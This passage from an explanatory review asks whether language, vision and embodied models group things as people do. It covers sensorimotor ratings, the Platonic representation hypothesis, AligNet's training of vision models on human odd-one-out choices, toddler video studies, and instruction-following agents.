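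Text evidently contains a good deal about bodily experience, including movement, since every part of the body scored at least as high as taste. Taste may have scored low partly because people rated over 80 per cent of the words below 1 for it, which left little variation to predict. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) uses a similar method to predict the Lancaster ratings of more than 34,000 English words. But in such studies human ratings determine which parts of the embeddings count, so the results show that the embeddings contain the information, not that a model would use it without help.

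In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small model that also processes images, by training it a little further on human ratings of 2,358 English concepts. They then used RSA to compare its ratings with people's on an evaluation set of 1,572 concepts. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after fine-tuning.

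Some of what the model learned carried over between languages and between types of rating. Fine-tuning it on Dutch ratings raised its English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement about actions also rose, from about 0.11 to 0.35. Fine-tuning on questions and answers, however, hardly improved the model's ratings.

Before fine-tuning, the model rated most senses and body parts about equally for "shouter". Afterwards, it gave high ratings to hearing and the mouth, as people did. A few thousand ratings could not have taught it about every new word, so it must have used information it had already learned. At least part of the earlier gap therefore arose because it had not learned to turn that information into human-like ratings.

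This result counts against the idea that a learner needs its own body to acquire this sort of knowledge. It doesn't show that reading alone is enough, since people with bodies supplied the corrections. Collins argued that a learner needs correction from other people, though he meant something much richer than a file of ratings.

### A record of human life or the shape of the world?

The simplest explanation for why text-only models agree with people is that the models learned human groupings from human writing, which already reflects people's bodies, needs and customs.

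A more ambitious explanation is that different learners converge because they are learning about the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see reflects a deeper reality. They proposed that models' embeddings become more alike as the models improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. If they are right, a machine might come to share many human groupings without learning from people.

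Researchers can test for such a shared structure by matching words with pictures using only the distances within each set. Suppose that in a language model "cat" and "dog" are 1 unit apart, "dog" and "lorry" 5, and "cat" and "lorry" 6. In a vision model, pictures Y and Z are 1 unit apart, X and Z are 5, and X and Y are 6. The distances fit only if X is the lorry, Y the cat and Z the dog, so the matching needs no labelled pairs.

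Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe several experiments of this kind in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Schnaus and colleagues matched language and vision models without any paired examples and correctly classified 51 per cent of the images in a standard ten-category test, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Aho and colleagues used known pairs of words and pictures to match two new words with two new pictures. The matches were right about 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known pairs, and about 90 per cent of the time with 83.

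Language models also converge with one another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested 67 of them on supplying a word from its description. The models that did well had similar embeddings, while the weaker ones differed from each other. This fits the Platonic hypothesis, but one would also expect it if the better models had learned more from much the same human writing.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that embeddings from different sources have a similar structure, but reject the conclusion that this structure must belong to reality. It might come from the methods researchers use to make embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. Pictures and text are also not independent sources, because people photograph things that interest them and write about those things too. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

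Smell offers a fairer comparison, because a molecule's chemistry doesn't depend on human perception. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Kumar and colleagues, who found that chemically similar molecules tend to get similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only the chemistry could predict the type of description with a score of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So some of the structure in human descriptions comes from the world, but chemistry did not fully predict how people would describe a smell.

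Evidence from colour naming suggests that humans influence models' judgements. Marjieh and colleagues also studied how models name colours in different languages. They asked GPT-4 to choose names for 330 colours in English and then in Russian, which has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 made this distinction in Russian, using *siniy* as the main name for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The researchers gave it the same hex codes in both languages, so the difference in its answers must have come from the language.

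Both explanations may be partly right. Cats and dogs share so many features that very different learners might group them together, whereas red and violet seem alike mainly to creatures with eyes like ours. To find out how much each explanation accounts for, researchers would have to separate the influence of the world itself from the influence of what people say about it.

Researchers could test whether a model mainly copies human groupings or mainly follows the structure of the facts by changing the text it learns from. Suppose a model learned only from writers who class whales as fish but accurately report that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. It should group whales with fish if it mainly copies human groupings, and with mammals if it mainly follows the structure of the facts. Researchers could also change the learner's experience, for example by training a vision model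 on footage from cameras that no person had aimed. If its groupings still came to match those of language models, shared human choices would be a much poorer explanation for the match. Comparing language models with models trained to act is a step in this direction, provided that the models trained to act did not simply learn from human demonstrations.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

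Many human ratings are available online, so a model's training data may include them. Researchers call this data contamination. The colour, taste, timbre and loudness data that Marjieh and colleagues used came from earlier publications, and the Lancaster norms have been public since 2019.

Marjieh and colleagues reduced the risk of contamination by using new data for pitch and consonants. GPT-4 scored 0.92 for pitch, which suggests that it didn't need to have seen the particular ratings. It could still have read textbooks on musical pitch, and its explanations of its ratings mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. That would count as contamination if the claim were that the model had worked out the pattern for itself, but a text-only model is meant to learn from what people have written.

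Contamination also can't easily explain the pattern that Xu, Peng and colleagues found. The Lancaster norms contain the ratings for both senses and actions, so a model that had memorised them should have done well on both, which would have hidden the gap. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o-mini's poor ratings before fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using simple word embeddings and collecting new ratings. Their predictions for each word did use human ratings, but only of other words. As models are trained on more published research, good scores on old norms will become harder to interpret.

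### Whose answers do the models match?

Most of this work uses English, and its participants do not represent people in general. The raters for the Glasgow norms came from one university community, averaged about 22 years old, and were 72 per cent women. The raters for the Lancaster norms were users of an online job site and averaged 35. When GPT-4 matches ratings of how exciting or pleasant things are, it is matching the answers of mostly young people in Glasgow.

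The Chinese and Dutch results suggest that text carries information about bodily experience in more than one language, but they don't show that a model will match speakers of each language equally well. In the colour-naming test, GPT-4 matched English speakers' choices better than older models did, but the results of a separate laboratory experiment matched them better still. GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 colours, while people chose it for 15. Models could match speakers even less well in languages with much less writing online, but Marjieh and colleagues did not test any.

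*Can GPT replace human raters?* also cites earlier research in which models agreed less with ratings by children and people outside Europe. Differences in bodies are unlikely to explain both findings. A simpler possibility is that these groups wrote less of the models' training text. Young children, for example, know how a cup feels and what a dog sounds like but write very little about either.

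## Can human similarity judgements be taught to vision models directly?

Most vision models, unlike people, pick the cat as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. One remedy is to train them on people's answers. If a model then judged new things as people do, it would have acquired a human-like sense of similarity without having a body or growing up among people. How much this training can achieve depends partly on why the models go wrong.

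### Why do some networks agree with people more than others?

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a wide range of image-trained networks with the human choices in THINGS. The networks differed in size, training images, architecture (how a network's units are arranged and connected) and training objective (what the training rewards). To separate the effects of these factors, the researchers examined groups of networks that differed in only one of them.

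How well a network agreed with people depended much more on its training objective than on its architecture. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Across all the networks, agreement with people was only weakly correlated (0.10) with accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Training rewards a classifier for telling a lizard from a fern, but not for placing the lizard closer to a dog than to the fern. So it can become excellent at naming things without arranging them by similarity as people would.

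Some training objectives don't use names. One kind rewards a network for treating two altered copies of a photograph as alike. Networks trained this way agreed with people more if they were also rewarded for keeping different photographs apart, even though some networks without this second reward did better on ImageNet. Networks trained on two older objectives, reassembling the shuffled pieces of a picture and working out which way up a picture should be, agreed with people much less.

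The training pictures mattered too. The best networks had learned from captioned photographs or from an especially large and varied collection. After the researchers fitted a simple adjustment to human choices, these networks matched people on 60 to 61.5 per cent of triplets, against a human ceiling of about 67 per cent. Networks trained on captioned collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures reached similar scores, so more pictures would probably not have closed the gap.

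The networks' embeddings captured food and animals better than sporting or royal objects. A crown and a throne look nothing alike and are related only through the institution of monarchy. For sporting objects, the networks trained on captions or on the very large collection did much better than the rest. Captions can link a racket to a ball even though the two don't look alike.

The networks' architecture made little difference here. It is the closest thing they have to inborn brain structure, the first of Dreyfus's three constraints on how people generalise. The data and the objective did matter, and they loosely resemble his other two constraints, since the data determine what a learner experiences and the objective determines what counts as success. Engineers chose both for these networks, whereas Dreyfus thought that people's bodies supply them.

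The comparison doesn't show that brain structure matters little in humans. All these networks were designed to process pictures, and they may differ far less from each other than from a brain. A baby's brain also starts with a structure shaped by evolution, whereas a network usually starts training with random connections.

### Newer models and a box of rocks

These results are now dated, because many newer models can look at several pictures and answer questions about them. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, tested such models on 360 photographs of rocks. They asked each model to rate how similar the rocks looked in all 64,620 possible pairs, on a scale from 1 to 9. For older networks, they calculated the similarities from embeddings instead.

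They then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model, and rotated and stretched each space to fit a human one as closely as possible. Seven of the human dimensions corresponded to properties such as lightness, grain size and shininess. The average correlation across the eight dimensions was 0.76 for the best vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B), 0.65 for a network trained on captioned pictures and 0.54 for an image classifier. For the dimension that captured how red or green people found the rocks, the correlation was 0.75 for Qwen and 0.01 for the classifier.

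The researchers also used the spaces to predict how people generalise. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort igneous rocks into ten types. A standard formula that uses Shepard's exponential curve predicted their answers from how similar each rock was to the examples of each type. The formula explained 83.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers when similarity was measured in the human space, and about 89 per cent when it was measured in GPT-4o's.

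This probably doesn't show that GPT-4o sees rocks in a more human way than humans do, because most pairs of rocks had received only one or two human ratings, which made the human space very noisy. When Sanders and colleagues added five more properties that people had rated, and let the formula weight all the properties, the figures were almost the same, at 92.1 and 92.8 per cent.

The newer models' lead over the older networks may also come partly from how the researchers tested them. The researchers gave the newer models images of both rocks together and a question to answer about them. For the older networks, they compared embeddings produced from each rock separately. Still, none of the models had been trained specifically to match people's judgements of these rocks.

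### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler and colleagues later tried to correct vision models with a method called AligNet. The millions of human choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful models trained directly on so few pictures quickly overfit, fitting them too closely and losing many of their earlier skills. AligNet avoids this in three steps.

In the first step, the researchers made a "teacher" from SigLIP-So400m, a model that had learned from captioned pictures. They left the model itself unchanged and fitted an adjustment to its embeddings. If x is the list of numbers for a picture, the adjusted list is

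x′ = Wx + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of numbers to add. The fitting procedure chose W and b to match human choices, with a penalty for disturbing which pictures were already close neighbours.

The teacher had to match how divided people were as well as which answer they preferred. Most triplets in THINGS have only one human answer, so the researchers used a statistical model of all the choices to estimate the probability that people would keep each pair together. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the teacher's are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the mismatch for one triplet is

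p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃).

Suppose that 70 per cent of people would pair the fox with the cat, 20 per cent the cat with the starfish, and 10 per cent the fox with the starfish. A teacher that gives 50, 30 and 20 per cent to the same pairs has a mismatch of 0.09, using natural logarithms. One that gives 98, 1 and 1 per cent has a mismatch of 0.59. Both make the starfish the odd one out, but the second gives that choice far too high a probability. The fitting raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent.

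The second step used the teacher's similarity judgements instead of people's. The researchers ran more than a million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted them into clusters of similar pictures. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher assigned to each pair.

In the third step, they retrained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving the students' connection strengths too far from their starting values. The students included image classifiers of three sizes, a model that writes captions, a smaller SigLIP model, and two models trained on unlabelled pictures, DINOv1 and DINOv2.

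### Before and after

To see where models and people disagreed, the researchers collected a new dataset called Levels, in which 473 people made odd-one-out choices, with five answers for each triplet of pictures. Each triplet showed three quite different kinds of thing, three of the same kind, or two of one kind and one of another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each model chose the same picture as most people, before and after retraining.

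| Pictures in the triplet | Classifier before | Classifier after | DINOv2 before | DINOv2 after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 36.1 | 67.7 | 57.4 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| All the same kind | 46.0 | 60.0 | 57.7 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 88.7 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 89.2 |

Before retraining, the middle-sized classifier was good at spotting the odd one out when the other two pictures showed the same kind of thing, which is close to what it had learned to do. When all three pictures showed different kinds of thing, it did barely better than guessing, and AligNet helped most in these cases.

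As before, a score higher than the one in the last column means only that a model predicts the majority's answer well. On pictures of the same kind, every student still scored below the human figure, and DINOv1 did not improve.

After retraining, the students also tended to be unsure about the same triplets as people. The researchers took slow answers as a sign of doubt and compared people's response times with how evenly a model spread its probabilities. Across three kinds of triplets, the correlation rose from between about 0 and 0.2 before retraining to about 0.4 to 0.5 afterwards.

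Two general-purpose models with no AligNet training scored lower than the students on the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority on 61.3 per cent of the triplets with three different kinds, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 55.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, was already close to the level of agreement between people. Models may therefore be able to reach human-like answers without special training on similarity, though such training may be quicker.

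### How much did the human choices contribute?

AligNet gives a student model both the teacher's general knowledge of pictures and the correction toward human judgements. To separate the two, the researchers also trained students on a version of the teacher without that correction.

For triplets showing three different kinds of thing, this alone raised the classifier's score from 36.1 to 56.2 per cent, nearly two-thirds of its total gain. It lowered DINOv2's score from 57.4 to 49.4 per cent, so DINOv2's improvement came from the human choices. For pictures of the same kind of thing, the classifier gained 11 of its 14 extra points without the human choices.

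The researchers also picked out the 200 pairs of pictures on which the two versions of the retrained classifier differed most, with both pictures in each pair coming from the same ImageNet category. They asked 49 people how similar the contents of the pictures were. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the version with human correction and at −0.12 with those from the other version, which seemed to rely more on features like colour and style. The test somewhat favoured the corrected version, because the researchers had told people to ignore superficial visual features.

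The 4.7 million human choices adjusted the teacher in a very simple way. Multiplying by W and adding b can stretch, mix and shift the numbers the teacher already has for a picture, but can't add any information about it. Those numbers must already have contained the information needed to place a fox closer to a cat than to a starfish, but with too little weight. The human choices mostly supplied better weights, and so addressed the question of weights that Goodman and Tversky raised.

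### Did the lesson carry beyond the human data?

Dreyfus doubted that a network corrected by a trainer would generalize to new cases as people do. If he was right, the models should have improved mainly on the objects and tasks in THINGS.

The models' agreement with people improved well beyond the judgements used for training. In their earlier comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a similar adjustment to choices about some THINGS objects, and agreement also improved for objects they had left out. The AligNet students also did better on tests in which people had arranged pictures on a screen instead of picking an odd one out. Under RSA, the classifier's correlation with these arrangements rose from about 0.05 to 0.75 for one set of pictures and 0.66 for another. Its correlation with numerical ratings of varied objects rose from 0.09 to 0.70. These studies used different participants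 and different tasks.

The improvement was more uneven for finer distinctions. THINGS uses one picture of each object, so people's choices can't show which two of three sofas they find most alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues found clear gains in matching ratings of animals and of cars, but not of fruit, furniture or vegetables. They suspect this is because animals and vehicles appear more often in THINGS. If so, the training helped most where people had given the most examples, which is closer to what Dreyfus would have expected.

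A defender of Dreyfus can also question how new these cases were. The teacher had learned from a huge number of captions before anyone showed it an odd-one-out choice, and the captions' writers had already sorted many things into human categories. The defender could count all these writers as trainers, as with language models.

AligNet copies the similarity judgements that people form through living, but not the process that forms them. If more people began to eat insects, they might come to group crickets with prawns as they cooked, ate and talked. The model would keep the old grouping until somebody collected new choices or captions and retrained it.

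### When the answer depends on another picture

The way people group pictures can also change within seconds. For example, a picture of a deer led people to group a dog with a horse-drawn cart and leave out a canoe. An embedding that gives each picture one fixed list of numbers can't capture such changes. AligNet's student models use fixed embeddings, which its designers list among its limitations.

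Born and colleagues added a part that changes the weights to suit a reference picture. It turns the embedding of the reference picture, c, into a table of weights A_c, and the similarity of pictures i and j becomes

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j.

In a simplified version with two features, the dog has 2 for "animal" and 0 for "vehicle", the canoe has 0 and 2, and the horse-drawn cart has 1 and 2. Multiplying each pair's matching features and adding the results gives 2 for the dog and the cart, 4 for the canoe and the cart, and 0 for the dog and the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer triples the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the dog and the cart score 6, the canoe and the cart score 2, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. The real model learns its own weights and can apply them to any combination of the numbers in an embedding, including combinations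 that have no name.

The human data came from an experiment in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones and counted the rejected picture as the odd one out. About a million of these triplets served as training data. The table shows the percentage of new triplets each model got right.

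| Model | No new training | Trained, ignoring the reference picture | Trained, using the reference picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| Classifier with AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |

AligNet improved all three models on this task before they had any training for it, which is further evidence that what it teaches transfers to new tasks. Using the reference picture then added about 7 to 10 points, depending on the model, but the models needed a million new examples based on human choices to learn to use it.

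The gain may overstate how well the models handle context. Participants judged only that the two chosen pictures were both like the reference picture in the middle, not that they were like each other. A model could therefore score well by dropping whichever picture was least like the reference, without changing any weights. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the triplets may have introduced regularities of its own. They compared their model with versions that ignored the reference picture, but not with this simple rule, so it is unclear how much the changing weights added.

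A reference picture is also a narrow kind of context. In Goodman's example, a thirsty person regroups the three glasses without being shown anything new. Born and colleagues suggest adding goals and motivational states to later models. A designer could represent thirst as one more input, but would first need data on how thirsty people group things.

### Does closer agreement always help a model learn?

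Human-like similarity should help a learner generalise in ways people find correct. Most of the AligNet students did become better at learning a category from one example, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a set of pet photographs. But when Muttenthaler and colleagues made the comparison with the unadjusted teacher, they found that most of this improvement came from the teacher's general knowledge and the method of passing it on. The human correction added a small but fairly consistent gain, which appeared in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset.

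The human choices may have mattered more when the test examples differed from the training examples. In one set of tests, a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. All the students improved on these tests, and so did the teacher model when the researchers retrained it on its own judgements. On one test, some students scored higher than the teacher, which would be surprising if they had improved only by copying its knowledge.

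Results for unusual pictures varied. On photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. Average gains were below two points for blurred or otherwise damaged pictures and for drawings and sculptures, and the SigLIP models became slightly worse. Training a model to group foxes with cats doesn't help much if a picture is too blurred for the model to recognise the fox.

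Training a vision model directly to agree with people can make it worse at other tasks. When the researchers trained two models on the THINGS choices without a teacher, both nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* had found a milder conflict. Adjusting a model only to match human choices produced slightly better agreement than also preserving which images it already placed close together, but the model did worse on other tasks.

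Human-like similarity isn't enough by itself either. A network trained from scratch on the AligNet judgements alone learned roughly which things are similar, but not enough detail to tell them apart. It agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the other students, but after one example of each ImageNet category it recognised only about 27 per cent of new pictures, compared with 56 per cent for a SigLIP model of the same size.

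In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models. Models whose similarity judgements agreed with people's either a great deal or very little tended to learn better from a few examples than those in between. They concluded that human-like similarity is often sufficient for learning from limited data, but not necessary.

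A U-shape would mean that making a very unhumanlike model slightly more humanlike could make it a worse learner before it became a better one. AligNet made its student models much more humanlike in one step, which may be why most of them benefited. Stronger models also have less to gain. SigLIP2, a more capable successor to SigLIP, improved less than SigLIP after the same retraining, and on the unusual pictures it barely improved or got worse.

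## What changes when machines learn by acting or from one another?

AligNet copies people's similarity judgements. Other projects have tried to reproduce some of the experiences that lead people to make those judgements. Researchers have trained networks on what toddlers look at, taught simulated agents to carry out instructions, and let groups of agents develop words together. Each approach supplies something that Dreyfus or Collins thought machines lacked. But researchers usually test whether these systems recognise objects, complete tasks or communicate successfully, and seldom test whether they judge similarity as people do.

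### Turning a toy duck around

A toddler who turns a toy duck around sees its beak and, a second later, its tail. The two views look different, but the toddler doesn't need to be told that they show the same duck, because the object in a person's hand rarely changes from one second to the next. According to the slowness principle, the brain uses this continuity to learn similar representations for things it sees close together in time.

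Researchers can train networks on the same principle. Some of the networks in the earlier comparisons learned to treat two altered copies of a photograph as alike. Here, the network learns to treat two frames from one video as alike instead. If s_ij is the similarity the network gives to frames i and j from the same video, its error is

−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ exp(s_ik/τ)].

The sum covers j and all the other pictures in the comparison, and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose the network gives two views of the duck a similarity of 0.8, while the first view has a similarity of 0.3 to a spoon and 0.1 to a cup. If τ is 0.5, the error is 0.48. If training raises the similarity between the duck views to 0.9 and lowers the spoon's to 0.1, the error falls to 0.34. The formula resembles the one that researchers fitted to people's odd-one-out choices, but here the order of the frames determines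 the right answers.

In *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023) tested this with first-person videos of people turning objects in their hands. The 360 objects belonged to 12 categories that children learn to name early, such as cups, ducks and trucks. After training each network, the researchers used labelled pictures to fit a simple classifier to its embeddings, then tested the classifier on new objects.

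| What the network learned to treat as alike | New pictures classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Two altered copies of one frame | 46.5 |
| Two frames from one video | 73.8 |
| Frames from any videos of one object | 71.9 |
| Pictures of any objects in one category | 69.1 |
| Nothing (trained directly on category names) | 73.6 |

Seeing an object from several sides helped the network about as much as being told its category. Results were similar whether the two frames were less than a second or ten seconds apart. The test used only 36 new objects and two runs of each kind of training, but the gap between the first two rows is large.

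### Where toddlers look

Toddlers also choose what to look at. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with the same 24 toys. Each person wore a head-mounted camera and eye tracker. The researchers cut a small square from each frame around the point where the person was looking, and trained networks to treat squares close together in time as alike. For comparison, they trained other networks on squares from the middle of the frame or from random places. The table shows how often a classifier then recognised the toy.

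| Position of the square | Toddlers' recordings (%) | Adults' recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the person looked | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Middle of the frame | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Random | 73.6 | 74.2 |

Following the toddler's eyes was much better than looking at random, but only 2.5 percentage points better than using the middle of the frame. The second gap is probably small because people turn their heads towards what interests them. When a separate network was trained on each person's recording, the networks trained on toddlers' recordings did better on average than those trained on adults'. Toddlers looked at a toy for longer while holding it, which gave their networks more views of the same thing in a row.

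These results support Dreyfus's claim that having a body gives experience a useful order. They don't show that this order leads to human-like similarity judgements, because the researchers tested only whether the networks could recognise the toys. A network could recognise a duck from every side and still represent it as more similar to a yellow brick than to a swan.

The toddlers were also at least a year old and already knew a lot about objects, while the networks started with no such knowledge. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, used recordings that began earlier, from a camera that one child wore from 6 to 31 months of age. Networks trained on the recordings as video represented objects more accurately than networks trained on the same frames as separate pictures. This fits the idea that the order of experience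 matters, but the networks learned only from recordings of what the child did, not from actions of their own.

### Things in the same room

Learning from views close in time can also connect different objects. A child having lunch may look at a mug, then a kettle, then the mug again. Aubret, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Object Semantic Similarity with Self-Supervision*, imitated this by joining short clips of single objects into long sequences. They assigned 80 categories of objects to eight places in and around a home, such as the kitchen, bathroom and garage. Each new clip had a one in ten chance of coming from a different place than the last. The network also learned to match each picture with the name of its category.

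The researchers then tested the network with triplets in which two objects came from one place and the third from another. One of the network's last layers tended to group the two objects from the same place. It did this much less when each clip in the training sequence came from a different place than the previous clip.

Objects from the same room often have similar backgrounds, which might have explained the result. To rule this out, the researchers also assigned the categories to places at random, so a mug might share a "kitchen" with a toy bus. The network learned these groups nearly as well, so the order of experience can make two things seem alike even if they have nothing else in common.

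But this order depends on how people arrange their homes as well as on the toddler's body. The toddler sees mugs and kettles together because people keep both in kitchens. A child with the same hands and eyes would have a different series of experiences in a household that kept toys beside the kettle.

The test used triplets, but the researchers took the right answers from their own list of what belongs in each room and left a comparison with human judgements for later work. An earlier layer of the network was better at grouping objects by category than by place, so the network's odd one out could depend on which layer the researchers used to measure similarity.

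### Knowing what you did

Someone who turns an object sees it from different angles and also knows how they turned it. Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2024), in *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects*, cite an experiment in which some people turned unfamiliar objects while others watched recordings of the same views. Those who had turned the objects later recognised them better.

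The researchers suggest that movements reveal what objects of the same kind have in common. For example, turning a teapot halfway round from the spout usually brings the handle into view. Someone who sees only pictures of the two views doesn't know what movement connects them. The researchers therefore trained networks both to treat the two views as alike and to match each pair with a description of the movement between them.

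They compared these networks with others that learned only from neighbouring views. On a large collection of filmed objects, information about the movement raised category recognition accuracy from 94.2 to 96.1 per cent. When the networks learned from only a tenth of the objects, accuracy rose from 73.0 to 78.4 per cent. Information about movement therefore seems useful, though many examples can largely make up for its absence.

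However, none of the networks moved anything. The researchers calculated the movements from existing recordings or simulations. The networks learned how movements change what a person sees, but they never chose a movement or had a reason to make one.

### A caregiver's voice

In *Caregiver Talk Shapes Toddler Vision*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2023) simulated a toddler who held and turned toys in a virtual house while a caregiver occasionally named one. The caregiver's sentences were based on real speech to children under two.

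Real caregivers don't name toys very often, and when they do, it is often a toy the child isn't holding. In the simulation, the caregiver named a toy in about one frame out of ten, and only half the time was it the one the toddler was holding. A play session lasted 20 frames, so the network received the right name about once per session.

This made it better at recognising categories than a network that received no sentences, though not as good as one whose caregiver always named the right toy. Doubling or halving the number of useful names changed the result considerably. When names were extremely rare, the network was worse at recognising individual toys than if the caregiver had said nothing.

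The simulation adds some of what Collins thought machines lacked, because other people's words help organise what the network sees. But the speech went only one way, so the caregiver couldn't notice or correct the network's mistakes. The researchers also left out touch and the caregiver's gestures. As with the other toddler studies, they tested whether the network could recognise things, not which things it judged similar.

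### An agent that follows instructions

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, taught a simulated agent to act in a small two-dimensional grid that contained balls, boxes and keys in six colours. The agent could see part of the grid, turn, move forward, and pick up, drop or open things. Six verb phrases, three objects and six colours made 108 possible instructions, such as "pick up the blue key" and "stay away the red ball".

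The agent learned by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded actions. A scripted program carried out the instructions in 10,000 episodes, and the agent learned to choose the same action as the program at each step. It began with no information about what the words meant. After training, it succeeded about 95 per cent of the time when told to get away from an object, and 85 per cent when told to approach one or pick it up.

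Milano and Nolfi then compared the list of numbers the agent used to represent each instruction with the lists from language models. They used a measure called precision at 15. For each instruction, they found the 15 closest other instructions in the agent's representation and the 15 closest in a language model's, then calculated what proportion appeared in both groups. If nine appear in both, for example, the score is 9/15, or 0.6. They averaged the scores over all the instructions.

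The agent scored about 0.7 with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with about 0.14 expected by chance. Milano and Nolfi report a range of 0.70 to 0.73, though their table of averages gives slightly lower figures. The three language models scored between 0.83 and 0.93 with each other. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared ways of organising meaning, much as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts.

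The scores look less impressive for shorter lists. The table also includes BLIP and CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and BERT, an older language model.

| Compared with the agent | Nearest 1 | Nearest 5 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Qwen | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| BLIP | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
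| BERT | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| CLIP | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The agent and the language models agreed only about 5 per cent of the time on which instruction was closest to a given one. This is surprising because some instructions, such as "go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball", require exactly the same behaviour. If both the agent and a language model had put such pairs closest together, they would have agreed far more often.

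Shared words might explain much of the agreement. Each instruction has the same verb phrase as 17 others. Suppose two systems both group instructions by verb phrase, but order each group at random. On average, they will share k/17 of their k nearest neighbours, which gives scores of 0.06, 0.29, 0.59 and 0.88 for k = 1, 5, 10 and 15. The scores for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are roughly four-fifths of these figures in almost every column. Grouping by colour would give the same figures, since each colour also appears in 17 other instructions. Milano and Nolfi showed that the agreement was too great to be due to chance, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the systems simply group instructions by shared words.

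The agent's experience of acting was also limited. During training it copied the program's actions and didn't have to deal with the results of its own, although Milano and Nolfi contrast it with models that learn passively. Part of its vision system had already learned from ImageNet, whose categories come from people. The agent had no needs, so a key was useful to it only because an instruction mentioned one. People had also chosen the vocabulary and decided which behaviour counted as obeying each instruction. Milano and Nolfi didn't compare the agent with people, so the result shows some agreement between machines, but not that acting made the agent's judgements more human.

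### Robots and the names of actions

Robots face a richer world, although many learn in simulation first. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that recognises actions in videos with a separately trained model that controls a simulated robot arm. The researchers fitted a simple conversion between the two models' embeddings, then tested whether an action in one model could be matched with the same action in the other. The matches were right more than 60 per cent of the time, and more often for tasks that the models performed successfully.

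The researchers counted two actions as the same if they had the same instruction, such as "take the steak off the grill". The arm's model received this instruction as part of its input, and the video model had learned from videos paired with text. Some of the structure the models share could therefore have come from human language. When Zhu and colleagues trained the two models together to make their embeddings more alike, the video model's accuracy at recognising actions rose from 71.6 to 74.9 per cent. This suggests that acting and watching can help each other, but it doesn't show which actions people would find most alike.

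Physically similar movements can be very different actions. Pushing a glass across a table and knocking it over can begin in almost the same way, while opening a drawer and opening a jar require different movements even though we use the same verb for both. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that language groups some variations of movement together and separates others. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, mostly learn to represent actions by physical measurements. Their training doesn't explicitly require these representations to follow the groupings in language.

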